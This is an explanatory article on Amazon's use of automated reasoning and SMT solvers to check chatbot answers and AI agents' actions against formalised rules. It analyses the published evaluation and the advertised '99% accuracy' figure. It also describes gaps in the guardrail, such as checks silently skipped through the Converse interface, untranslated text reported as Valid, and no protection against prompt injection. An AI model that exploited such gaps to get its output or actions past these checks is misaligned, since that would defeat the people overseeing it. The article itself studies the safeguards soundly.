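# Amazon's automated reasoning and formal-methods approach to generative AI safety

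## What is automated reasoning, and how did Amazon come to use it on generative AI?

Automated reasoning is the use of computer programs to search for and check logical proofs. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, has applied it to its own infrastructure for about a decade, mostly to questions of security such as who can open a given file. Since December 2024 AWS has also offered it as a safeguard for generative AI. Its tools translate an organisation's written rules into logical formulas, and a program then works out whether a chatbot's answer agrees with them, or whether an action that an AI agent is about to take does. (An agent is a language model with permission to operate software: to issue a refund, say, or change a booking.)

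Alignment research, probably the better-known branch of AI safety, studies a model's goals and dispositions and how training shapes them. Amazon's tools check a model's output without changing the model.

### What a proof is

Nihill (2026), in *AWS's Automated Reasoning Group has a way to fight AI hallucinations*, gives an example with two rules: sharks are fish, and no fish live on land. Therefore, sharks do not live on land. The conclusion follows in the strict sense that it cannot be false if both rules are true, and this can be checked without observing any sharks.

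A program can establish the same thing by adding the opposite of the conclusion to the two rules and looking for a situation that makes all of them true at once. That situation would have to contain a shark living on land. But the first rule makes the shark a fish, and the second says that fish do not live on land, which is a contradiction. In symbols, with S for "is a shark", F for "is a fish" and L for "lives on land", the formulas S → F, F → ¬L, S and L cannot all hold together. The search for a counterexample therefore fails, and this failure proves the conclusion because the program has ruled out every possibility by logic instead of trying animals one at a time. Without the second rule, a shark living on land would be consistent with the first rule, and the program would return it as a counterexample.

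Amazon does this with programs called SMT solvers, short for "satisfiability modulo theories". "Satisfiability" refers to the question just asked, whether a set of formulas can all be true together. The "theories" let a solver handle more than plain true-or-false statements. All Things Distributed's *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (2019) lists text strings, dates and internet addresses among the things AWS's solvers reason about.

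The second rule in the shark example, that no fish lives on land, is false as it stands, because mudskippers are fish and spend much of their lives out of the water on mudflats. If "mudskippers" replaces "sharks", the solver produces an equally good proof of a false conclusion. Every step in the logic is still valid, but one of the rules it starts from is wrong. Any proof is about a description of the world, and its conclusion applies to the real world only as far as that description is accurate.

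Logicians call a method of proof *sound* if everything it proves really does follow from the premises. One false proof is enough to make a method unsound, so soundness in this sense does not come in percentages. Nor does it vouch for the premises. (Philosophers also use the word of a single argument whose logic is good and whose premises are true. The mudskipper argument is unsound in that second sense, although a sound method produced it.)

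### Proofs about the cloud

Amazon's use of these methods owes much to Byron Cook, a computer scientist whom DARPA's *Byron Cook* credits with founding the company's Automated Reasoning Group. Cook was already known for Terminator, a tool that proves that a program will eventually stop running. He joined Amazon in December 2014, according to TWIML's *Byron Cook*, and the work began that year as a quiet pilot project. The plan, according to notes on one of his talks in High Scalability's *How do you explain the unreasonable effectiveness of cloud security?*, was to find security problems where logic might help, apply existing tools, and add the failures to a list of research questions. The group itself dates from 2016. Amazon Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty* describes a first demonstration day that year, when the team showed AWS's security staff Tiros, a tool for answering questions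 about a customer's network. That work led to a second tool, Zelkova, which matters most for what came later.

Zelkova analyses access policies. An AWS customer who stores files in the cloud writes a policy, in a fixed format, stating who may do what to them. Each statement in the policy allows or denies access and names a user, an action, a resource and, optionally, a condition. A request gets through only if some statement allows it and none denies it. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues explain the method in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, using the example of a folder of university course material. Under policy X, students may read the exam, and teaching assistants may read the exam and the answers. Under policy Y, everyone may read everything in the folder, except that students may not read the answers.

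An obvious way to test the two policies is to check whether a student and an assistant can each read the exam and the answers. Both policies give the right result in all four cases. Zelkova instead translates each policy into a formula over three variables (the user, the action and the resource) that is true exactly when the policy grants access, then uses a solver to check whether one formula implies the other. X implies Y, meaning that Y allows every request X allows, but Y does not imply X. Y also lets a student open the class roster, and it lets someone who is neither a student nor an assistant open the answers, because its one denial applies only to students. The four tests miss that Y makes the folder readable by the whole world.

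A test checks only a case that somebody thought of, typically a question like AWS's example "Can Alice view this document?", while a proof covers every request that the formula describes, including those from users who do not exist yet. Backes and colleagues call two less computationally demanding alternatives "unsound". Scanning policies for suspicious patterns, such as wildcards, ignores how statements interact, and searching for counterexamples only up to a fixed size misses any larger ones. A sound analysis takes more computation. Wildcards put the problem in a class called PSPACE-complete, for which no known method is fast in every case, though Backes and colleagues found that Zelkova resolved 99% of questions about real policies in under 160 milliseconds.

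AWS built two services on Zelkova that its customers use directly. IAM (Identity and Access Management) Access Analyzer lists the outsiders who can reach a customer's resources. The customer then judges whether each one's access was intended, and doesn't have to write down a property to prove. S3 Block Public Access protects buckets, the containers in AWS's S3 file store. It checks whether a policy would open a bucket to the public and, if so, blocks the access. If the solver runs out of time, the service treats the bucket as public and locks it, because a sound tool must not report a bucket as closed without a proof.

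A solver needs the everyday word "public" defined as a formula. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) describes the definition AWS settled on. It starts with the accounts, networks and users that a policy names as trusted, and counts any access beyond that limited set as public. Internet addresses do not fit this scheme well because a single office may use a great many of them, so Zelkova treats a policy as public if the number of addresses it admits exceeds a threshold. A policy just under the threshold can therefore come with a correct proof that it is not public, even if the customer would call it public.

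The conference talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* presents a simplified Zelkova rebuilt from the published paper and argues that formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for checking access policies. That seems fair for a policy of two statements, since a careful reader would spot the hole in the course folder. It is less convincing for policies with dozens of statements, where a denial in one place can undo a permission in another, so no line can be judged safe or unsafe by itself.

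### When the rules are in English

Access policies are unusually well suited to proof because they are already written in a formal language. Zelkova analyses the same file that AWS enforces. The format has no loops or other programming constructs, and a fixed program translates it into formulas the same way every time. The solver therefore works on something very close to what the customer cares about.

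Even so, defining exactly what the format means took work. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust*, Cook mentions that people within Amazon had trouble agreeing on the details of the policy language. And when the company replaced the engine that decides every access request, about a billion a second, it proved the new engine correct and, as Amazon Science reports, also compared it with quadrillions of real decisions. The comparison was presumably worth doing because a proof shows that an engine meets its specification, the exact statement of what it must do, while customers depend on what the old engine actually did.

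A staff handbook is written in English, so its rules can be ambiguous. A rule that employees may request leave after a year of service might not specify whether unpaid absence counts towards the year, or whether the year restarts if someone resigns and is rehired. Somebody has to decide these questions before the rule can be written as a formula, and different readers may decide differently. A chatbot's answer about the rule is also in English, so it too needs translating before a solver can compare the two.

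For most of the field's history this was work for specialists, so formal proof was confined to aircraft, chips and other systems where mistakes have serious consequences. Cook told El Español's *El futuro de la inteligencia artificial es neurosimbólico, no estadístico* (2026) that defining what to prove is by far the hardest part. The work became easier when language models turned out to be fairly good at reading documents and drafting the logic, which is called autoformalization. The drafts are imperfect, as El Español notes, but a person can correct a draft much faster than write one from scratch. AWS and others use the term "neurosymbolic AI" for this combination of a neural network that handles the language and a symbolic solver that handles the proof.

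This arrangement makes it possible to formalise a vast number of rules that nobody would have formalised by hand. It also relies on a language model to translate them, and if the model mistranslates a rule, the solver will produce a flawless proof about the wrong rule. In All Things Distributed, Cook lists getting autoformalization right among the biggest challenges, along with the difficulty groups of people have in agreeing on what their own rules mean, which would remain even if the translation were perfect.

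### The products, 2024 to 2026

Amazon's first product of this kind was Automated Reasoning checks, a feature of Bedrock Guardrails, which is a set of filters that customers can place around the language models they run on AWS. Amazon released a preview on 3 December 2024. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) presented the feature as a remedy for hallucinations, the fluent false statements that language models sometimes produce, and used company HR policies as its main example. Amazon made the feature generally available on 6 August 2025. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promised "provable assurance" and, in the same sentence, accuracy of "up to 99%". These claims are hard to reconcile, because a sound proof has no accuracy rate.

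In December 2025 Amazon extended the method from what a model writes to what an agent does. Amazon's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) announced Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which operates outside the agent's own code and blocks unauthorised actions. It was still in preview in January 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). The end product is again a file in a formal language, Cedar, which AWS designed for access rules, so part of the earlier advantage returns.

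AWS Greenlight went into preview at the start of December 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), it drafts rules for an agent from a company's documents and records, checks those rules for conflicts, and blocks any tool call (a structured request by the agent to run a function) that breaks an approved rule. Expansión's *Limitar los agentes de IA los haría inservibles* (2026) traces it to 18 months of joint work between AWS's AI researchers and its automated reasoning teams.

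By then the Automated Reasoning Group had a new head. Nihill still described Cook as its leader in January 2026. In May AWS hired Shawn Bice, previously a vice president for security and AI at Microsoft, to lead the group, according to an internal memo quoted in CRN's *Microsoft VP Of Copilot Security And AI Joins AWS*. Infocom also describes him as the group's head at the Greenlight launch. The passages CRN printed do not mention Cook, but in June *The Fundamentals Behind the Future of AI* (Young, 2026) still described him as a vice president and distinguished scientist at Amazon.

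AWS now argues for the method by pointing to how errors compound. According to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, its chief executive, Matt Garman, said in the launch keynote that an agent with a 0.1% error rate per step would complete 1,000 steps without error only about 35% of the time. (The exact figure is nearer 37%, and it assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them spoils the job.) A rule that holds in every case does not become less reliable as the agent takes more steps. Garman also said that the logic leaves no chance of misinterpretation. Bice was more careful. Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* reports him saying that a proof holds only for the policies and the system that the customer has specified and modelled. The logic supports Bice's claim, because misinterpretation happens when somebody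 turns the rules into formulas, before the solver starts work.

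## How do Automated Reasoning checks test a chatbot's answer?

Before any user talks to the chatbot, language models translate a company's written rules into a policy model, a set of variables and logical formulas, and people who know the rules correct it. Each time the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and the answer into the same variables, and an SMT solver checks whether the answer follows from the rules. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at AWS, describes the whole system. The two programs are the Policy Model Creator, which handles documents, and the Answer Verifier, which handles answers.

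### Turning a document into a policy model

The Policy Model Creator first splits the document into short passages, because language models reason less reliably over long texts full of irrelevant material. A language model reads each passage, picks out the statements it can express in logic, and writes the variables and rules they need. Its input includes its earlier declarations for that passage, so that it doesn't give one thing two names. If the output contains an error such as malformed syntax, the program returns the faulty lines with the reason they failed, and the language model repairs them.

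AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* has a simple example about parental leave. It uses three variables: `isFullTime` (true or false), `tenureMonths` (a whole number) and `eligibleForParentalLeave` (true or false). One rule connects them:

(isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12) → eligibleForParentalLeave

Under the rule, any full-time employee with more than 12 months' service is eligible for parental leave. The rule doesn't determine whether anyone else is eligible, though a person reading it would normally assume that newer employees aren't. If a chatbot tells someone with three months' service that she qualifies, the solver cannot refute the answer from this rule alone. It also needs a rule that nobody else is eligible. An and colleagues seem to take this extra rule for granted, since they use almost exactly this case as an example of an answer that contradicts a policy.

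Different passages often use different names for the same thing, so the program merges variables. It converts each variable's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and combines variables whose embeddings are close into one. Variables that share a name but fall into different groups get new names. The program then rewrites all the rules to match and removes exact duplicates. It does not prove that the groups are correct. If it wrongly keeps `tenureMonths` and `monthsOfService` separate, a rule about one has no effect on the other.

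The formulas use only a small part of logic. A variable can be true or false, a whole number, a decimal, or one value from a fixed list, such as the types of leave a company offers. Rules combine variables using "and", "or", "not" and "if-then", the four arithmetic operations, and comparisons such as "greater than". They contain no quantifiers, the logical equivalents of "every" and "some", so each variable describes a single case, such as one employee or one visit to the park. A rule that every team must include someone with first-aid training is awkward to express because it concerns all the members of a team. It needs its own variable, such as the number of trained members.

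An and colleagues justify the restriction by arguing that policies written for people rarely need complex quantification, which seems reasonable for refunds and leave. They do allow variables to be multiplied together, which makes problems much harder to solve, and no program can solve every such problem over whole numbers. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that rules with exponents or irrational numbers may cause the check to time out.

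### Checking the policy model

A linter, a program that looks for common mistakes, flags variables in the draft that no rule uses, rules that contradict one another, and groups of rules that share no variables with the rest. AWS also tells customers to look for rules that have lost their "if" condition. If the draft contains `eligibleForParentalLeave` on its own, the solver treats it as a fact that the employee is eligible, so any conversation with an employee who isn't will contradict the policy. Rules without conditions are useful mainly for limits that always hold, such as an account balance that cannot go below zero.

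Some contradictions appear only in particular cases. An and colleagues tried the system on Ryanair's refund policy, which begins by refusing refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated. Further on, it lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline denied boarding. The language model turned both passages into absolute rules:

(didFlightOperate and not didPassengerTravel) → not isRefundEligible

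(flightDisruptionReason = DENIED_BOARDING) → isRefundEligible

These rules can both be true as long as nobody who misses an operating flight was denied boarding, so a check that only tests whether all the rules can be true together would pass them. A question from a passenger who missed an operating flight and had been denied boarding exposed the fault. The system reported the situation as impossible and returned the two rules responsible, so the reviewer could see where to add the exception.

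People can also read the rules, either in the solver's own notation or in stilted "if … then …" English. A fixed template produces the English, so no language model can introduce an error at that point. Reviewers can comment in ordinary language, and a language model will adjust the rules. Reviewers need to read carefully. As an example of clear drafting, AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* recommends a sentence that gives parental leave to full-time employees with "at least 12 months" of service. The sample formula on the same page requires more than 12. AWS doesn't present one as a translation of the other, but an employee with exactly 12 months of service would qualify under the sentence and not under the formula.

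Testing is the other way to find mistakes. A customer can write a question, an answer and the verdict they expect, and run all three through the Answer Verifier. If the result is wrong, the fault may be in the rules or in the translation of the test. Tests generated by the solver avoid this uncertainty because no language model has to interpret them, so if a reviewer disagrees with a result, the fault must be in the policy model. For instance, the solver might find that the parental-leave rule allows a part-time employee with 30 months' service to be eligible. A reviewer who knows that part-timers never qualify would see that a rule is missing.

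Since the product's launch, AWS has added tools to help customers test, review and revise their policies. *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) announced tests drafted from the source document. *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) introduced links from each rule and variable to the original text, so that a personnel manager can check a rule against a familiar sentence. Each new policy now comes with a "fidelity report" that scores, from 0 to 1, how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it. These scores can help a reviewer find weak spots, but a high score doesn't prove that any given rule is right. In June 2026, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) introduced workflows that revise a policy with less manual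 work. AWS's reason for adding them is that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

AWS suggests asking a language model to rewrite documents in dense legal prose as plain if-then rules before uploading them. This probably makes the rules easier to extract, but each rule then goes through two translations by language models. AWS tells customers to compare the rewritten version with the original.

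### Translating the answer

The Answer Verifier turns a question and its answer into premises (P) and a conclusion (C). In an example from AWS, someone with 18 months' full-time service asks about taking parental leave, and the chatbot says yes. P is then `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 18`, and C is `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`. Premises can also come from the answer, as when a chatbot replies "yes, if you work full-time". An answer that makes several claims produces several pairs of premises and conclusions, which the system checks separately.

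AWS calls the description attached to each variable the most important factor in translation accuracy. An employee is more likely to mention "two years" than "24 months", and if the description of `tenureMonths` reads only "how long the employee has worked", the language model may enter the wrong number or leave the variable out. AWS recommends spelling out such unit conversions in the description.

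To catch mistranslations, the system gives the same text to three language models and compares the results. A word-for-word comparison would be of little use, since "more than 12" and "not 12 or fewer" look different but mean the same. A solver compares the meanings instead, and each pair gets a confidence score:

confidence of (P, C) = (number of translations T where T ⊨ (P → C) and T ⊭ ¬P) ÷ (total number of translations)

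The symbol ⊨ means "entails", and ⊭ means "does not entail". A translation supports a pair if it entails "if P, then C". The condition T ⊭ ¬P excludes translations that entail this only because they rule out P. For example, a translation might contain the contradictory rules "a senior may enter the park" and "a senior may not enter the park". Both can be true only if the visitor isn't a senior, so without the condition, this translation would support any claim about seniors.

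If all three language models produce the same pair, its score is 3/3. If one produces the opposite conclusion, the system returns two pairs, with scores of 2/3 and 1/3. The formula also counts models whose translations entail a claim without being equivalent to it, so it is slightly more permissive than AWS's description of the score as the percentage of models that gave equivalent interpretations. For example, if one model writes "seniors may not enter" and the other two write "seniors may not enter in the low season", the narrow claim scores 3/3 because the broad one entails it, while the broad claim scores 1/3.

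An and colleagues require a score of 3/3 by default. Customers can set the threshold anywhere between 0 and 1, but with three translations many values are equivalent. A threshold of 0.9 has the same effect as 1, requiring all three to agree, while 0.5 requires two. A high score shows that the language models agree, but they can all misread a sentence in the same way.

### The seven findings

The solver checks each translated claim against the policy model, M. As in the shark example, it searches for a counterexample, here a situation that fits the rules and premises but makes C false. It also checks whether the rules exclude C.

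The table lists the seven possible findings in the order the system checks for them, along with AWS's advice to developers from *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*.

| Finding | Condition | What the application should do, according to AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Too Complex | The text or its translation exceeds the size limits | Split the text into smaller parts, or tell the user that the check failed |
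| Translation Ambiguous | Confidence is below the threshold | Ask the user to clarify |
| No Translations | The language models cannot express the text in the policy's variables | Serve the answer without this check, or use another filter |
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P: the rules contradict the premises | Ask the user to clarify, and review the policy if the problem persists |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C: the rules and premises entail the opposite of the conclusion | Rewrite the answer, and block it if several attempts fail |
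| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C: the rules and premises entail the conclusion | Serve the answer and keep a record of the proof |
| Satisfiable | Neither C nor ¬C follows from M ∧ P | Add the missing conditions, or ask the user about them |

The system has to test for Impossible before Invalid and Valid because anything follows from a contradiction. In the Ryanair example, the rules and premises together entail both that the passenger can have a refund and that she can't. If it hadn't tested for Impossible first, the system could have called either answer Valid.

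An answer is Valid only if the rules force it to be true. If it agrees with every rule but could still be false, it is Satisfiable. The preview version did not make this distinction and returned only Valid, Invalid or No Data, according to AWS's *Minimize generative AI hallucinations with Amazon Bedrock Automated Reasoning checks*.

The system explains each finding. For Valid, Invalid and Impossible, it returns the rules responsible, in enough detail for someone to repeat the proof with a different theorem prover. For Satisfiable, it returns one scenario in which the answer is right and one in which it is wrong. For an ambiguous translation, it returns two competing readings and a situation in which they differ. The system also warns about claims that are always true or always false, whatever the policy, such as "you are either eligible or not".

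### The park-admission example

An and colleagues illustrate this with a price list for a park. Regular admission is $50, and the low-season fee is 75% of that. Visitors over 65 qualify for a 40% discount, but any discount carries a flat processing fee of $10. Visitors can pay up to half of their "final admission" in credits, which the park sells in fives. Each credit costs $0.60 and is worth $1 at the gate. Using credits caps the discount at 25%. A 10% federal tax "applies to the final expense".

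A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot replies that $35.40 is not enough. All three language models translate the exchange the same way, so the confidence score is 1.0. The premises are that the visitor is a senior, that it is low season and that she has $35.40, and the conclusion is that she cannot enter.

The answer looks right at first. The discount lowers the low-season fee from $37.50 to $22.50, the processing fee raises it to $32.50, and tax brings the total to $35.75, leaving her 35 cents short.

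Using credits saves her $0.375 overall, even though it reduces her discount. With 25% off, the fee is $28.125, or $38.125 with the processing fee, which is $5.625 more than before. She can pay up to half of that total in credits, which come in fives, so she can use at most 15. These cost $9 and pay for $15 of admission, saving her $6. The table gives the full calculation, and its last column applies the tax differently.

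| | No credits | 15 credits, tax on what she spends | 15 credits, tax on the admission fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After discount | $22.50 | $28.125 | $28.125 |
| With processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 | $38.125 |
| Cash towards the fee, before tax | $32.50 | $23.125 | $23.125 |
| Cost of credits | – | $9.00 | $9.00 |
| Tax | $3.25 | $3.2125 | $3.8125 |
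| **Total** | **$35.75** | **$35.3375** | **$35.9375** |

If she buys credits and pays tax on the money she actually spends, the visit costs $35.3375, about six cents under her budget. The solver returns this case as a counterexample to the chatbot's "no". It also finds that she cannot enter if she buys no credits. The chatbot's answer is therefore Satisfiable, meaning it is true in some situations that fit the premises and false in others.

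An and colleagues put the same question to two language models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and both rated the chatbot's answer valid. Each ruled out credits because of their smaller discount, without calculating the cost. One question put to two models is too little to show how often this happens, but the mistake is plausible, and a solver that searches every case the rules allow won't make it.

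However, the solver's result depends on one interpretation of the tax rule. "Final expense" could mean everything the visitor spends, including the $9 on credits, or it could mean the admission fee before she decides how to pay it. The solver's figures show that the policy model uses the first interpretation, since they leave her $23.181 in cash for the gate, which is what remains of $35.40 after subtracting the tax and the $9. If the tax applies to the admission fee instead, it comes to $3.8125 and the total is $35.9375, which is more than the $35.40, so this route fails. If she has no other way in, the chatbot's "no" follows from the rules, the correct finding is Valid, and the two language models would have given the right verdict.

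Other phrases in the price list also affect whether she can enter. The policy model limits credits to half of the fee before tax. If "final admission" meant the fee including tax, which is $41.9375, she could use 20 credits and get in for $33.9375. The list is also unclear about whether a senior has to take the discount. The 25% discount saves her $9.375 but adds a $10 processing fee, so with credits she would be better off without it. She would then pay $35.25, even with tax on the admission fee, and could enter.

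A solver can explore the consequences of each reading but cannot determine which one the park intended. The feedback also does not make the choice easy to notice. The variable `finalAdmissionFee` is 38.125 before tax in one printed scenario and 35.75 with tax included in the other.

The chatbot can avoid the problem by answering, "If you don't use credits, $35.40 is not enough." This is provable under all of these readings, because without credits she would pay $35.75 with the discount and $41.25 without it. The wording "$35.40 is not enough unless you use credits" would still raise the question of what happens if she does use them. The two scenarios that the system returns differ in whether she buys credits, so they point towards stating that condition in the answer.

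### What the application does with a finding

Automated Reasoning checks report problems but do not block anything. An answer the solver has proved wrong still reaches the user unless the developer has written code to stop it. Other parts of Bedrock Guardrails, such as the content filters, can block text themselves.

AWS mainly recommends using the findings to rewrite rejected answers in a loop. The application sends the rejected answer back to the chatbot's language model with the finding and the relevant rules, asks for a corrected version, and checks it. AWS suggests stopping after two to five rounds. AWS then allows the application to return either a standard fallback message or the best answer so far with a warning, though the solver has not proved that answer and may have disproved it.

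When one answer produces several findings, the application has to combine them. AWS supplies sample code that picks the most severe finding, and it ranks No Translations as less severe than Valid. If an answer contains one claim that the solver proves and another that the language models cannot express in the policy's variables, it produces a Valid finding and a No Translations finding, and the code reports the whole answer as Valid. AWS says elsewhere in its guide that a Valid result covers only the translated claims and that developers should treat untranslated text as a warning sign. An application that copies the sample code without also inspecting the untranslated text will miss that warning.

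Developers can also leave the checks out by accident. When they call a language model and its guardrails together through an interface called Converse, the Automated Reasoning step doesn't run unless they mark some text for checking. The request still succeeds with no error, and the only sign that the step was skipped is a usage counter that reads zero. AWS tells developers to confirm that the counter is above zero, and recommends a separate interface, ApplyGuardrail, which checks whatever text it receives.

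The checks need a complete answer, so they do not work with streaming, the usual practice of showing a chatbot's words as it generates them. An and colleagues report an average delay of 5 to 15 seconds per check, largely because of the three translations. The feature supports only US English. It does not protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the language model in text, or detect off-topic answers. AWS directs customers to its other filters for both.

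AWS's documentation gives different limits for the size of a source document. The preview accepted up to 6,000 characters. The current user guide sets the limit at 50,000 characters and 5 megabytes, but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock endpoints and quotas* lists 122,880 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That would be roughly ten times as much English text. The same list sets limits of 200 variables and 500 rules per policy, and two policies per guardrail. AWS's *AutomatedReasoningPolicyDefinition* gives higher maximums for the file format, 600 variables and 1,500 rules, but customers cannot raise the quotas.

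These limits are tight for a large organisation. When An and colleagues ran the Policy Model Creator on a real 274-page document, it produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables, nearly ten times as many variables as a customer's policy can contain. AWS recommends splitting large subjects into separate policies, such as one for leave and another for expenses. This works well when the subjects are independent. If a rule in one policy has an exception in another, somebody has to notice the exception and copy it across, or the solver will apply the rule without it.

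## What does the claim of 99% accuracy measure?

AWS advertises Automated Reasoning checks as up to 99% accurate. The closest published result is a "soundness" of 99.4% in the paper by An and colleagues. Soundness here means the share of all checks that did not end in a wrong Valid verdict, which differs from its meaning in logic. In the same test, the system gave a Valid verdict to only 14.9% of the correct answers. Its accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

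### The advertised figure

When AWS previewed the feature in December 2024, it told customers that automated reasoning tools are "not guessing or predicting accuracy". In August 2025, AWS published *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), and in a shorter notice that month it promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". Cook told Werner (2026), in *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems*, that the feature "can verify accuracy by up to 99%". In June 2026, AWS repeated the claim about correct responses in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) and added a promise of "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing".

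AWS published no test, dataset or definition of accuracy with these announcements. "Detecting correct responses" sounds like recall, the share of correct answers that receive a Valid verdict, but the published recall is far below 99%. AWS made the claim three months before An and colleagues first posted their paper on 12 November 2025, so the figure probably comes from internal tests. The soundness rate is the most likely measure, since An and colleagues give 99% as their target for it.

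Whatever the 99% figure measures, AWS can learn how often the whole system gives the right verdict on English text only by testing it on examples. AWS's announcements contrast this kind of sampling with proof.

### The test

An and colleagues started from ConditionalQA, a set of questions about documents, where answers often hold only under certain conditions. They used 391 of its questions, which cover 59 documents. Human annotators had supplied correct answers to 377 of these and marked the other 14 as impossible to answer from the document.

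Very few of the answers were wrong, so An and colleagues made more by mechanically altering correct ones. Suppose the correct answer to a question about parental leave is "yes, if you work full-time". Removing the condition leaves "yes", which is true for some employees and false for others. Reversing the claim gives "no, if you work full-time", which contradicts the policy. They also merged opposite answers into one that contradicts itself. The three methods produced 56, 112 and 4 wrong answers respectively. With the 14 unanswerable questions, the test had 186 answers that should not receive a Valid verdict and 377 that should, 563 in all. Because language models can translate the same text differently each time, the researchers ran every question-answer pair three times, which gave 1,689 decisions.

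The Policy Model Creator generated the policy models, and nobody corrected them. In this respect the test was harder than normal use, since AWS tells customers to review their policies. But the documents were relatively easy. In the November 2025 version of the paper, An and colleagues call them "small and self-contained" and attribute the quality of the unreviewed models to this.

Mechanical alterations may also be easier to catch than the mistakes chatbots make. A chatbot is more likely to overlook an exception on another page than to turn a correct "yes" into a "no". An and colleagues acknowledge that their altered answers may not represent real errors well, and leave testing on naturally occurring errors to future work.

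The evaluation scored every decision as either Valid or not Valid, so the other six findings all count as the same result. Calling a correct answer Invalid counts as the same mistake as calling it ambiguous. The published table therefore does not show how often an Invalid verdict is right, although AWS advises developers to rewrite such answers and eventually block them.

The altered dataset is not public, so outsiders can use the product but cannot rerun the test. No independent replication seems to have appeared. One would be feasible, because the paper explains the alterations well enough for another group to make a similar set from ConditionalQA. It would be useful, too, since nearly all of the researchers work for the company that sells the product. (The paper declares no competing interests.)

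### The results

With the default setting, which requires all three translations of an answer to agree, the system gave 179 Valid verdicts. Of these, 169 were right and 10 were wrong. The main measures follow from these counts and from the 1,131 decisions (377 × 3) in which the answer was correct:

soundness rate = 1 − 10 ÷ 1,689 = 99.4%

precision = 169 ÷ 179 = 94.4%

recall = 169 ÷ 1,131 = 14.9%

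In this test, about one Valid verdict in 18 was wrong, though someone who reads "99% accurate" will probably assume that about one in 100 is.

An and colleagues compared the system with several other ways of checking an answer. One was an LLM judge, a language model that reads the document, question and answer and gives a verdict. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, as the judge, and in the strictest version they approved an answer only if three judgements agreed. SelfCheckGPT gets several responses from a language model and checks them for inconsistencies. LINC, an earlier research system, also translates text into logic for a solver, but it gets several translations from one model and takes a vote among the solver's results.

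The last two rows of the table are imaginary checkers that never read the answer. Their scores follow from the make-up of the dataset.

| Checker | Soundness rate | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Wrong Valid verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, all three translations agree | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% | 42.4% | 10 of 179 |
| Automated Reasoning checks, two of three agree | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% | 43.5% | 14 of 205 |
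| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% | 50.2% | 27 of 344 |
| LLM judge, all three judgements agree | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% | 52.9% | 30 of 396 |
| LLM judge, one judgement with extended thinking | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% | 67.0% | 49 of 671 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 93.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% | 83.8% | 118 of 1,094 |
| LINC | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% | 37.4% | 1 of 76 |
| Approves everything | 67.0% | 67.0% | 100% | 67.0% | 558 of 1,689 |
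| Approves nothing | 100% | – | 0% | 33.0% | none |

Amazon's system was 42.4% accurate, whereas approving every answer unread would have been 67.0% accurate. Accuracy is a harsh measure for a cautious checker, because failing to approve a correct answer counts as much as approving a wrong one, but AWS uses the word in its advertising.

The 99.4% figure is also uncertain because it depends on only ten errors. If the 1,689 decisions were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the soundness rate would run from about 98.9% to 99.7%, so the true value could be slightly below Amazon's 99% target. But each pair appears three times, so the decisions are not independent and the real uncertainty is probably greater.

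### How a checker can score 99%

A wrong Valid verdict requires two things: the answer has to be wrong, and the checker has to approve it. The share of wrong answers that a checker approves is its false-positive rate, here 10 ÷ 558, or 1.8%. The soundness rate is therefore

soundness rate = 1 − (share of answers that are not valid × false-positive rate)

On the benchmark, this figure is 1 − (33.0% × 1.8%), or 99.4%. The 33.0% depends on how often the chatbot is wrong, or in this case on how many wrong answers the researchers created, and not on the checker.

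The same result can come from how often the checker says Valid and how often it is wrong when it does:

soundness rate = 1 − (share of answers approved × share of approvals that are wrong)

Amazon's system approved 10.6% of the answers, and 5.6% of those approvals were wrong. Wrong approvals therefore made up about 0.6% of all answers, which gives the score of 99.4%. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%, and one that approved only 1% of answers would score at least 99% even if every approval were wrong. A checker that approved 1.8% of answers at random would match Amazon's score on this benchmark, though a third of its approvals would be wrong.

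An and colleagues recognise that a checker can raise its soundness rate by withholding approval, so they also report recall. They look for the highest recall among checkers with a soundness rate of at least 99%. This rules out checkers that approve almost nothing, but whether a checker reaches 99% still depends on the mix of answers it checks.

Precision depends on the mix too. If c is the share of answers that are correct, then

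precision = (c × recall) ÷ (c × recall + (1 − c) × false-positive rate)

The next table applies both formulas to Amazon's default setting and to the strict LLM judge. It keeps their recall and false-positive rates fixed as the mix changes, which is a simplification because a better chatbot would probably make subtler mistakes.

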